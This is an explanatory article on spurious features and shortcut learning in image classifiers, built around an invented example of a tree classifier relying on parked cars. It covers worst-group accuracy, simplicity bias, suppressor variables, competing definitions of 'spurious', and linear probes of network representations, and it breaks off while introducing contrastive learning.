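# Spurious features in image classifiers: when content irrelevant to one task is a signal for another

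## How an image classifier comes to rely on cars when asked about trees

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label for it, such as "healthy tissue" or "street with trees". Most classifiers today are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using photographs that people have already labelled. The target is what the classifier has to predict from each photograph.

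A classifier can score well on its target while relying on the wrong part of the picture. This happens when other content tends to appear with the target in the training photographs. Such content is called a spurious feature. It predicts the target in the training data but isn't part of what the target means, and it may not predict it in other data. A core feature is part of the target's meaning, as trees are for the target "does this street have trees?"

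During training, the network computes a probability for every label on each photograph, and a number called the loss measures how far that output is from the human label. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label. In base 2, a probability of 50% gives a loss of 1 bit, 90% gives 0.15 bits, and 10% gives 3.3 bits. The training procedure shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction lowers the loss on a small batch of photographs, then repeats this with many more batches. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard goal as the lowest average loss over the training data. That average doesn't depend on where in the picture the evidence lies, so anything that makes the label easier to predict will lower it.

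### The street photographs

In an invented example, a city wants to know which of its streets have trees, and it has 1,000 labelled street photographs to train a classifier on. Cars and trees mostly appear together there, perhaps because the leafy districts are also the ones where residents park at the kerb. The table gives the counts for this city and for another invented city where cars and trees are unrelated.

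| Content of the photograph | Training city | Balanced city | Answer of the rule "cars, therefore trees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees and parked cars | 450 | 250 | right |
| Trees only | 50 | 250 | wrong |
| Parked cars only | 50 | 250 | wrong |
| Neither | 450 | 250 | right |

The rule "cars, therefore trees" (and "no cars, therefore no trees") is right on 900 of the training city's 1,000 photographs, or 90%, and wrong on all 100 mismatched photographs. A decision rule that a classifier learns and that relies on a spurious feature, as this one does, is called a shortcut. A network that answers from the cars alone with 90% confidence has an average loss of 0.47 bits, less than half the loss from guessing.

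In the balanced city, the same rule is 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Its accuracy in any city is the share of photographs that contain both cars and trees or neither, so it would fall below 50% in a city where people park mainly on treeless streets.

If the target for the same photographs changes to "are cars parked here?", the cars become the core feature and the trees become the spurious one. A classifier that responds to the cars works in both cities, while the shortcut of inferring cars from trees is 90% accurate in the training city. Researchers disagree about exactly what "spurious" should cover, but on any usable definition it describes a relation between content and a target.

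### Accuracy by group

Calculating accuracy over all the photographs together gives 90%, which hides the failure. Calculating it separately for each group reveals the failure. A group is all the images that share one target label and one value of the suspect feature, so each of the table's four rows is a group. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, which is 0% for the car rule. Average group accuracy is the mean of the group accuracies, regardless of group size, which is (100 + 0 + 0 + 100) / 4 = 50% for the car rule.

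The names are easy to confuse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets (2025)*, for instance, uses "average accuracy" to mean an average weighted by each group's size in the training data. By that measure, the car rule again scores 90%.

Suppose a second classifier responds to trees and is right 88% of the time in every group. Its overall accuracy in the training city is then 88%, lower than the car rule's, so anyone choosing by overall accuracy would pick the car rule. The tree classifier's worst-group accuracy is also 88%, compared with 0% for the car rule.

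Real networks show the same gap in a milder form. Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by pasting photos of birds onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly over water and landbirds mostly over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but 60.0% on the worst group, the combination of bird type and background it classified least accurately. On celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the target and gender as the spurious feature, they measured 94.8% average accuracy and 41.1% on the worst group.

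### Why the usual test misses the fault

Developers normally hold back some labelled photographs during training and test the finished classifier on them. If these photographs come from the same city, they contain the same mixture, so about 180 out of 200 would be matched and the car rule would again score about 90%. The test shows how well the classifier will do on more photographs like these, but it cannot distinguish a tree detector from a car detector, because the two give the same answer in nine photographs out of ten.

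Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, measured the effect on datasets much like the invented one. One has 1,000 artificial images, each with a small red square on a plain background. The target is whether the square is dark or bright, and the brightness of the background predicts this correctly in 98% of images. The trained network scored 97.5% on the 200 validation images, almost exactly what a rule based only on the background would score. On a test set with four equal groups it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% on the worst group. In a medical version, the target was breast cancer in tissue images, and the spurious feature was a difference in colour cast between two hospitals' images. The score there fell from 99.0% to 55.3%.

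Accuracy on the training images would not have revealed the problem, because the network for the red squares was right on all of them, including the 16 mismatched ones, which it had in effect memorised. The held-back set contained only two images from each mismatched group, so the accuracy for either group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A developer would also have had to suspect the background before computing accuracy by group.

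Researchers call a classifier that succeeds in this way a Clever Hans, after a horse shown around Germany in the early twentieth century that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in his questioner's posture and face, and that he answered correctly only when he could see a questioner who knew the answer.

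Cars have also misled models that analyze photographs of real streets. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) studied a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of a photograph rather than the whole image. They scored it by the overlap between the predicted and true regions, where 1 is perfect. For sidewalks, the score was 0.67 on photographs with cars and 0.40 on photographs without. Streets without cars might be harder to segment for other reasons, so this comparison alone does not show that the cars caused the difference. But when the researchers digitally erased cars from photographs, the segmentation of sidewalks changed markedly in 22% of cases.

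In the same study, a keyboard classifier gave a higher score to a desk with the keyboard erased (4.67) than to the same desk with the keyboard in place and the monitors erased (1.99). People also use context, and Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) accept in *Spawrious* that some reliance on it is harmless, but not when context alone is enough to trigger the prediction with the object absent, as seems to happen with the keyboard classifier.

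### Simplicity bias

The counts only partly explain why a network would rely on cars. A perfect tree detector would have zero loss in the training city, compared with 0.47 bits for the car rule, so a procedure that always found the best rule would learn to detect trees. The rest of the explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to use the easier of two predictive features, sometimes without using the harder one at all.

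Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) produced an extreme case in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined pairs of small images, a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck, and trained four kinds of network to tell the two combinations apart. Either half was enough to identify the combination, but all four networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. Replacing the vehicle half at random left their outputs essentially unchanged, even though a network trained only on the vehicles reached 95.4% accuracy.

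The digit was also the slightly better predictor, so the networks may have relied on it for its accuracy rather than its simplicity. Shah and colleagues tested this in a further experiment, using lists of numbers in place of images. They defined simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the two classes. One feature needed only one piece but could give at most 95% accuracy. Many others needed six pieces, and each of them could give 100%. The networks reached about 95%, and when the researchers scrambled the simple feature, accuracy dropped to 50%. With the simple feature removed, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and scored 100%. This is close to the case of cars and trees, though the data were artificial and the comparison assumes that cars are the easier feature. That assumption is a guess for real photographs, because cars have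 standard shapes but trees are large and green, and either could be easier to detect.

How much easier does the spurious feature have to be? Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derived a condition for a simplified mathematical model of a network. Write *s* for the strength of the spurious feature, *c* for the strength of the core feature and *m* for the share of matched images. The spurious feature dominates early training if

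*s* × (2*m* − 1) > *c*.

The bracket is the matched share minus the mismatched share. In the training city it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so early in training the network learns to use the cars faster than the trees unless the signal from the trees is at least 80% as strong as the signal from the cars. In the balanced city the bracket is zero, so the cars cannot have this advantage. While the condition holds, the network's expected loss is lower than that of a coin flip on matched images and higher on mismatched ones, which are the images that could correct its reliance on cars. The result covers only early training and leaves open whether the network later learns to rely on the trees as much as the cars.

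*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains which feature a network ends up using by treating learning as describing the labels in as few bits as possible, counting both the bits needed to state the rule and the bits needed to correct its errors. The number of bits needed to state the rule is fixed, while the number needed to correct its errors grows with the number of photographs. On 1,000 photographs from the training city, correcting the car rule's errors takes about 470 bits, so a perfect tree detector gives a shorter description only if it takes fewer than 470 extra bits to state. With 10,000 photographs from the same city, the limit rises to about 4,700 bits. More of the same lopsided data can therefore move a network from the shortcut to the core feature.

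To test this, the researchers trained networks on coloured handwritten digits and varied the size of the training set. The sizes at which the networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the predicted sizes, but the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt change. More data does not always stop networks from relying on spurious features. In some of the experiments, networks with even larger training sets stopped using the digit's shape and relied instead on a complicated watermark that predicted the label better.

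The bias also depends on how the network is designed and trained. *To Use or not to Use Muon (2026)* compares two optimisers, procedures for adjusting a network's weights, on digits with one added spurious pixel. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, did better when the pixel was faint, while the newer Muon did better when it was bright, because Muon learns several features at a more even pace. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias? (2025)*, changing the activation function, the formula applied at each unit of a network, was enough to steer learning towards either half of a paired image. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks in successive rounds under a constraint designed to diversify what they learn, and found that later rounds picked up substantially more information about the harder, photographic images.

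A classifier that relies only on cars is an extreme case. Lynch and colleagues trained classifiers on four dog breeds, each shown almost always against its own background, and then tested them with the backgrounds changed. In two versions of the test, every breed appeared on a background that had belonged to another breed, so a classifier that used only the background would have scored 0%. A standard network scored 72% on one version and 66% on the other, so it had learned a good deal about dogs but still misclassified many images because of their backgrounds. That network had already been trained on a large general collection of photographs, whereas the one that failed on the red squares started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that such earlier training makes complex features easier to learn. That would be consistent with these results, but the two tasks differ in too many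 other ways for the comparison to prove it.

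## Deciding which image content counts as evidence for a given target

Whether a tree classifier's reliance on cars is a fault depends on what its developers want it to use. They can decide this before testing by listing what the photographs contain and choosing, for each target, which content the classifier may use. Suppose the city in the invented example wants to know each street's tree cover, whether cars are parked there, and how well off the residents are. Some of the photographs also carry a photographer's watermark.

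| Content | Tree cover | Parking | Kind of neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Yes: they are what the city is measuring | No: they only tend to grow where people park | Only if their link with income holds wherever the city uses the classifier |
| Parked cars | No, except to correct for glare | Yes: they are what the city is measuring | Yes, where tests have confirmed their link with income |
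| Sky | No: trees hide it, but so do buildings | No: it has no bearing on parking | Its outline, which shows building heights, but not its colour, which shows the weather |
| Watermark | No: it shows who took the photograph | No, for the same reason | No, even if one photographer covered all the rich districts |

Even for trees, deciding which image content counts as evidence takes some thought. In *Treepedia 2.0*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2018) measured tree cover as the share of a street photograph that vegetation fills, and traced all the upright vegetation in 500 photographs by hand. An earlier method looked for green patches, so it counted grass and green shipping containers as trees. Shadows and changes in the light also affected its results. On one photograph it estimated 40.6% cover when the true figure was 21.9%.

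Income is not itself visible in a photograph, so the last column has no core feature in the strict sense and relies entirely on associations, which can be strong. Gebru, Krause and colleagues (2017), in *Using Deep Learning and Google Street View to Estimate the Demographic Makeup*, used software to identify the make, model and year of 22 million cars in 50 million street photographs from 200 US cities. They fitted a simple model to the cars in counties whose names begin with A, B or C, then used it to predict census figures elsewhere. Across 165 other cities, predicted and actual median income had a correlation of 0.82. *Modeling Urban Food Insecurity with Google Street View Images* (2025) attributes this success mainly to an association between cars and people. The photographs in the 2017 study are all from US cities and almost all from 2013, so the association might not hold in another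 country or decade.

A city could train one network for several of these targets, but it would still need a separate column for each. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* that features one task needs can be spurious for another. A network that both detects cows and recognises scenes has to register pasture, and may then use it to predict cows. They tested this on images of two handwritten digits side by side. In networks that learned to classify both digits, 33% of the measured sensitivity was to the wrong digit, compared with 26% in networks that learned only one. The networks that learned both were also less accurate on held-back images, at 84.6% compared with 87.4%.

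### Four statistical roles

The data can inform these decisions by helping to show which of four statistical roles the content plays. Trees are a core feature for tree cover. Cars are a confounded feature if they are correlated with trees only because a third factor influences both. For example, older districts might have both mature trees and houses without garages, so more cars are parked on the street. A suppressor is independent of the target but still improves the prediction, because it lets the model subtract noise from a core feature. Unrelated content, such as the colour of the front doors, is independent of the target and doesn't improve the prediction.

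Counting photographs can show whether content is associated with the target, but not whether it is a core or confounded feature, since both predict the label. That distinction depends on what the target means and how the photographs came about.

The same image content can help predict a target in one dataset and not in another. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a translucent watermark to some of the photographs. In one version, the watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a confounded feature. In another, it was on half of each, so it was no help in identifying the animal. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random dog photograph gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat photograph, where 0.5 is guessing. Networks trained on the confounded version scored 0.92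 on similar photographs but 0.79 on the balanced version. Networks trained on the balanced version scored 0.89 on both.

### Why a good tree classifier may use the cars

In the balanced city, cars say nothing about trees. Suppose a simple model judges tree cover from the brightness of the region where leaves would be, and that sunlight reflected off the cars also brightens that region:

leaf-region brightness = tree signal + glare

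car-region brightness = glare

For example, suppose a street with trees has a tree signal of 3 and no glare, while a treeless street has a tree signal of 1 and a glare of 2. The leaf region has a brightness of 3 on both streets, so it cannot distinguish them. Subtracting the car region's brightness gives 3 and 1. The best weights are therefore +1 for the leaf region and −1 for the car region, which recover the tree signal exactly, whatever the glare. The two weights are equal in size, but only the leaf region contains any information about the target. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) uses the same pair of equations to show that weights do not reliably indicate which regions contain evidence.

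The weights change if the glare reaches the two regions with different strengths. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) shows that if the leaf region is *a* × tree signal + *d*₁ × glare and the car region is *d*₂ × glare, the best weights are 1/*a* on the leaves and −*d*₁/(*a* × *d*₂) on the cars. If *a* = 1 and the leaves receive half as much glare as the cars, the weight on the cars is −0.5.

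Real noise is usually only partly shared between regions. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) also give the best weights for this case in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. For every +1 on the leaf region, the weight on the car region is −*c* × *s*₁/*s*₂, where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the noise in the leaf and car regions and *c* is the correlation between them. If *s*₁ = 2, *s*₂ = 0.5 and *c* = 0.9, the weight on the car region is −3.6, much larger in magnitude than the weight on the leaf region, even though the cars carry no information about trees.

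Suppressors are common in real data. Haufe and colleagues describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need the patient's age to interpret the reading. They suggest that lighting, weather and objects that partly hide the target could play the same role in photographs.

A complete ban on using cars could therefore make a tree classifier worse, so the table has an exception for glare. The classifier may use the cars to correct its reading of the leaves, but not as a reason to answer "trees". This permitted use also complicates tests that erase cars from photographs. Removing the cars and all their glare would leave the model's output unchanged, but removing only the cars, with their glare still on the leaves, would raise the output.

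Suppressors can still cause errors when conditions change. If a new camera angle halved the glare on the leaves, the old weights of +1 and −1 would produce the tree signal minus half the glare.

### Four standards for "spurious"

The definition of "spurious" used so far is one of several. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that researchers still have no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2026) examined 287 papers to see why researchers object to particular correlations. They developed four standards from a close reading of 65 of the papers, then applied them to the other 222. They also counted papers that used the causal definition usual in statistics, where a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other.

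| Standard | Papers | A model should use only correlations that... |
|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | 126 (44%) | hold on new data |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | are relevant to the task |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | do no social or ethical harm |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | a person would use for the same task |
| Causal definition | 12 (4%) | reflect cause and effect |

The exact percentages depend on the authors' judgement, because a paper could count under several headings and many did not define their terms clearly. Even so, causal definitions were clearly rare.

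Sometimes all the standards give the same result. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia detector that learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on patients for X-rays. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position varies between hospitals, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. The choice of standard matters more for cars in street photographs.

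Relevance is the standard behind the table of street content. Its advantage is that developers can apply it by thinking about the target, before they have any data from elsewhere. But what counts as relevant can depend on which labels are available. Bell and Wang give the example of a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train classifiers with 1,000 labels. The photograph shows a person posing with a fish they have caught, and is labeled "tench", the species of fish. The labels include "scuba diver" and "sturgeon" but not "angler" or "person", so only the fish counts as relevant. If someone added the label "angler", the person would become a core feature of the same photograph.

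Developers can measure generalizability, and it is close to what users want from a classifier. But no correlation holds in every possible dataset; for example, a correlation might hold in another city but not on another continent. The standard therefore means little until someone specifies which data matter, and Bell and Wang find that researchers rarely do.

One formal definition depends on where a model is used. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper on software that chooses between algorithms, defines a spurious feature as one that adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides in training, but not in deployment. Suppose that trees are sometimes hard to see. Cars would then be spurious for a classifier used in the balanced city, but not for one used only in the training city. The definition works less well if the trees are always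 visible and determine every label. Cars then add no information even in training, so they don't count as spurious, although simplicity bias could still lead a network to rely on them.

One way to decide what counts as evidence is to ask whether people would use it. People cope well with unfamiliar scenes, and they can check a rule that resembles their own. However, nobody has a complete account of human vision, and most psychological research has studied people from a narrow range of societies. The standard would also exclude some useful systems, such as the one Gebru and colleagues used to sort cars into 2,657 categories, a task few people could do for even a handful of images.

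The harmfulness standard covers correlations that are real and stable but still unacceptable. Online abuse often does mention minority groups, for example, but a filter that learns this will also penalise innocent mentions of them. Similarly, Gebru and colleagues could estimate a neighbourhood's racial makeup from its cars, and a city might not want that to influence its services. The weakness of this standard is that someone has to define the harm. Researchers often call gender spurious for predicting blond hair in celebrity portraits because gender is a sensitive attribute, but Bell and Wang think this correlation is unlikely to do much harm.

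The causal definition gives a clear answer about cars and trees. Felling the city's trees would remove them from new photographs, but banning parking would not. But a training set is a fixed collection of photographs taken without either change, and inferring causes from such data is very hard. Non-causal correlations can also be reliable. The tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so each can help predict the other.

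### When a spurious feature is harmful to a classifier

Some researchers use "harmful" in a technical sense unrelated to social harm. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make a classifier predict a class when no object of that class is present. They searched ImageNet for such features, confirmed them with real photographs, and described two types.

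In a class extension, the classifier applies a label to images outside the class. Many of ImageNet's hummingbird photographs include a bird feeder, and four classifiers labelled photographs of feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird". This error doesn't necessarily lower accuracy on the usual test images, so developers may discover it only after release.

The other type is a shared feature, which appears in two classes but more often in one of them. Water jets appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but ImageNet has more fireboats with jets, and classifiers labelled many fountains as fireboats. The types can overlap, as when a classifier labels bees on a feeder as a hummingbird.

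In the street example, a treeless street that gets the label "trees" because of its cars would be a class extension. This definition misses the opposite error. If a classifier answers "trees" only when it detects both trees and cars, cars alone never trigger the label, so they are not harmful in this sense. But the classifier is wrong about every street that has trees and no cars.

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, base their definition on an intervention. Imagine redistributing the cars at random among the training photographs, so that they no longer go with trees. If this makes the labels harder for a particular network to predict, the cars were harmful for that network:

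difficulty(images, labels) < difficulty(images, labels | do(cars))

Here "do(cars)" means intervening on the cars to break their link with the labels. One way to measure difficulty is to count the network layers an image must pass through before the answer settles. A suppressor is not harmful under this definition because it has no link with the target to break.

By this definition, a feature can predict the training labels perfectly and still be benign, provided it is harder for the network to learn than the core feature. Murali and colleagues joined pictures of clothing, the core feature, to other pictures that always matched the label. When the added pictures showed aeroplanes and cars, the network was still 99% accurate after the researchers blanked them out. When they showed handwritten digits, which are easier to learn, blanking them out reduced accuracy to 51%, about the same as guessing.

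The same feature can affect networks differently. The researchers also describe a white patch whose position reveals the label. The patch misleads a network that is sensitive to position but not one that ignores position, so a developer who switches to another kind of network has to assess the feature again.

A medical example from the same work shows that a causal link to the target doesn't always make a feature good evidence. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so the disease is the reason the drain is there. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 when the patients with the condition had drains, and 0.74 when they did not. It was therefore worse at recognising the condition in patients without drains, including those doctors have yet to treat.

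### The case for using context

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* that context contributes a lot to recognition, and that many researchers ignore this when they treat any background that regularly appears with an object as spurious. Identifying a particular dog in a photograph, for instance, may require seeing its owners. The review *Context in object detection* (2025) notes that even people find it hard to recognise a keyboard in a poor-quality image without seeing the objects around it.

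Backgrounds contain a good deal of information. Janouskova and colleagues cite an experiment on part of ImageNet in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the images that an object-only classifier got wrong. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models and found that replacing the natural background with a neutral one lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy on backgrounds with the object removed, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 labels.

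The same information misleads classifiers when the usual association doesn't hold. Bersch and colleagues also pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower on the backgrounds least related to the object than on the most related ones. Because every image in this comparison was a composite, the pasting is unlikely to explain the difference. Some backgrounds, more often scenes with signs of human activity, had the opposite effect. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, tended to predict "locomotive" or "bullet train" for scenes with railway tracks, even when the object was something else.

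Whether context is worth using therefore depends partly on how often the association fails. Suppose a street classifier uses both trees and cars, and is right on 96% of matched photographs (both or neither present) and 70% of mismatched ones. The tree-only classifier from the earlier example is right on 88% of each. In the training city, where 90% of photographs are matched, the classifier that uses cars is more accurate, at 93.4%. In the balanced city, where half are matched, its accuracy falls to 83%. The two classifiers are equally accurate when about 69% of photographs are matched.

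A city might still choose the tree-only classifier for its own streets, because overall accuracy isn't its only concern. If the results decide where to plant trees, a classifier that is wrong about 30% of mismatched streets could repeatedly disadvantage the same districts. As a compromise, Janouskova and colleagues propose classifying the object alone and the whole image separately, then choosing between the two answers based on their confidence and how clearly the object stands out.

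### What to write down before testing

Developers need to record three decisions: the target, the content that the classifier may use, and the places where it has to work. For the street trees, the record could be:

- Target: whether the photograph shows at least one tree. Hedges, grass and other greenery do not count.
- Permitted content: trunks, branches and leaves. The classifier may use cars and lighting to correct for glare, but editing out the cars and all their glare should not change its answer. It may not use watermarks.
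- Places: the named cities, seasons and cameras, with an estimate for each city of how often cars and trees appear without each other.

The labels have to match the stated target. Cai and colleagues traced upright vegetation, so their labels would not be quite right for a classifier that must exclude hedges. They chose places more deliberately, taking photographs from Cambridge in Massachusetts, Johannesburg, Oslo, São Paulo and Singapore, which differ in climate, tree species and amount of greenery. Before an existing classifier is used in a new city, the classifier's developers should revisit the list of places and then check whether the content they permitted is still good evidence in that city.

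## What a network retains of content its target does not need

If the city rules out cars as evidence for trees and trains a network on the tree labels alone, the network will usually still carry information about the cars. It first turns each photograph into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a representation. The last part of the network, the head, turns those numbers into a prediction for one target. Most heads are linear, meaning they multiply each number by a weight and add up the results.

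A representation might contain only two numbers, one that rises with the amount of foliage and one that rises with the number of parked cars. A tree head with weights of 1 and 0 is unaffected by the cars, but a parking head with weights of 0 and 1 could use the same two numbers. Since the loss depends only on the final prediction, nothing in training removes the car number once its weight in the tree head is 0.

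Finding information about cars inside a tree classifier does not prove that the classifier relies on it. A classifier that does rely on cars may also hold good information about trees, in which case retraining only the last layer may be enough to repair it. Another option is to remove the information about cars from the representation, but any parking head that shares the network would lose it too.

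### The linear probe

To find out what a representation contains, researchers train a new linear head on it for a different target. They call this head a linear probe. To look for cars in a tree classifier, a researcher would:

1. Freeze the trained network, so that its weights can no longer change.
2. Take off the tree head, run a set of photographs through the rest of the network and record the representation of each.
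3. Train a new linear head to answer "are cars parked here?" from the recorded numbers, using human labels for the cars.
4. Measure the new head's accuracy on photographs held back from step 3.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance, and with the accuracy of the same procedure on an untrained network with random weights.

The head is simple because a more powerful one could do much of the car detection itself, and its success would then reveal less about the representation.

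The untrained network is a stricter baseline than chance, because random weights preserve some of the information in a photograph. If a probe for cars scores 80% on the network trained on trees and 85% on an untrained one, training has removed some of the information about cars, even though 80% is far above chance.

The choice of photographs matters too. In the training city, a probe could reach 90% accuracy on cars just by reading the trees. Photographs from the balanced city avoid this. Another solution is to probe streets with trees and streets without trees separately. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, a software toolkit for auditing medical image models, express the same idea as a condition:

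*I*(representation; attribute | target label) > 0

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. The condition holds if the representation still contains information about the attribute, such as the presence of cars, when the target label is known.

Probes can also learn other shortcuts. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026), a study of how models represent diagrams, a probe's task was to report the colour of one node, labelled A. It scored 100% on image patches containing coloured nodes, but it was reading the colour of the patch without identifying node A. The researchers corrected this by adding diagrams with no node A, for which the right answer was "not applicable".

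### What survives training on one feature

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used probes to follow three features through training. They made 100,000 images of single objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained each network to recognise one feature, using subsets of the images in which the three features were unrelated, and then probed it for all three. Chance accuracy was 14.3%, because each probe chose among seven values.

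Probes could decode all three features above chance before the networks had any training. Colour was the easiest to decode and texture the hardest, and in two common network designs a probe could decode colour perfectly. A second set of images showed large letters made up of small letters. Probes on one untrained network identified both the large and the small letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance.

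Training on one feature made that feature easier to decode, unless it could already be decoded perfectly. The other two became harder to decode than in the untrained network but stayed above chance. In one of the designs, the unneeded information also decreased from layer to layer towards the output, so a probe's result depends on which layer the researcher probes.

Those features were unrelated to the label, whereas cars in the training city are correlated with trees. Hermann and Lampinen therefore repeated the experiment with a second feature that matched the target feature to varying degrees. The second feature stayed about equally suppressed until the match was very close, although they had expected it to become more decodable as the match improved. It rose slightly above its level in the untrained network only when the match reached 90%. The 90% figure does not apply directly to the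 street photographs, because an unrelated feature matched 10% of the time in this experiment and would match 50% of the time in the city.

When two features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, matching how easily each could be decoded before training. Training sometimes left the less favoured feature harder to decode than in an untrained network. Retraining the head may not repair such a network, since the suppressed feature could be the core one.

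### Decodable is not the same as used

Hermann and Lampinen also measured both use and decodability, in small networks that took lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. Half of each list held an easy feature, which a single linear layer can read, and the other half held a difficult one, which depends on a combination of digits. The difficult feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did from 50% to 100%. To measure how much a network used one feature, they tested the network on data where the other feature no longer predicted the label.

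The networks preferred the easy feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. Probes could decode the easy feature fairly accurately even when it matched the label 50% of the time and was useless for the task. They could decode the difficult feature reliably only when the network was using it. So if cars are easy to detect, a successful probe for cars is weak evidence that a tree classifier relies on them. A successful probe would be stronger evidence for content that takes a lot of computation to extract, though this experiment is very different from real photographs.

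The same distinction between information that can be decoded from a network and information the network uses applies to a well-known finding about medical images. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, froze it and replaced its head with one that predicted patients' self-reported race, which radiologists cannot normally identify from such images. The new head had an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients, 0.84 for white patients and 0.80 for Asian patients, where 0.5 is guessing. With a network trained to recognise individual patients, the figures were 0.83, 0.87 and 0.90.

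Networks trained directly to predict race did better still, with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.99. Body mass index and disease labels did not explain this result, since on their own they predicted race with AUCs of at most 0.55 and 0.61. When the researchers blanked out any one-ninth of the image and trained on the rest, the AUC for telling white patients from others stayed at 0.90 or 0.91. A developer who wanted to hide race from a diagnostic network would therefore have no obvious region to erase.

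These results show that a network trained to detect disease retains information about race. They do not show that training on disease put it there, because the experiment had no untrained network for comparison. The researchers also did not test whether the diagnoses depended on this information. They think networks probably use such cues in their decisions, and the possibility is serious, but the layer that predicts disease could give zero weight to the numbers that encode race.

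A study of knee X-rays superficially resembles this kind of result. Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans, using more than 25,000 images, according to Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*. Medical Independent (2025) reports an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knees do not reveal what people drink, and Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, points to differences between clinics and X-ray machines as the kind of cue the networks used. A network could also learn to predict the year of an X-ray, and attempts to remove such cues had little success because the networks learned others.

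Hill's team trained networks directly to predict beer and bean consumption and did not probe a frozen classifier. The study shows that the images contain cues associated with diet and that a network will learn them when trained on diet labels. It does not show whether a network trained to grade arthritis would retain or use those cues.

### Networks shared between targets

A network with separate heads for trees and parking has to represent both. Hu and colleagues found that networks relied more on the wrong digit when they learned to classify two digits at once. They also proved that this reliance on the other target's feature can occur even with unlimited training data. In their simplified model, each target has its own noisy feature, and the two labels agree with probability *m*. The best possible classifier for one target gives weight to the other target's feature unless *m* = 0.5.

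The street photographs show why. In the training city, 90% of streets with cars have trees, so detecting cars multiplies the odds of trees by 9. Suppose the foliage is hard to make out and, taken alone, suggests odds of 4 to 1 against trees. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise independent, the combined odds are 9 to 4 in favour, a probability of 69%. In the balanced city, cars are not evidence of trees, so the probability stays at 20%. Using cars as evidence gives the best predictions in the training city, so training on more photographs with the same mixture would not stop the classifier from doing it.

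Hu and colleagues show that even with a balanced mixture (*m* = 0.5), a classifier trained on limited data still gives some weight to the irrelevant feature, because the feature and the label correlate slightly by chance in any finite sample.

In tests of the theory on artificial data with known causes, irrelevant features accounted for 12.8% of measured sensitivity in networks that learned one target and 24.6% in networks that learned two. When the link between the labels changed, accuracy was 90.6% for networks with one target and 88.2% for those with two. The networks with two targets fitted their training data slightly better, so difficulty in learning both tasks does not explain their lower accuracy.

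Trying to make a shared network ignore something also causes problems. Many networks start with contrastive learning, which uses no human labels. The procedure makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping it or shifting its colours. It then adjusts the network so that the two copies get similar representations and different photographs get different ones. The network becomes less sensitive to whatever the alterations change, which researchers call an invariance.

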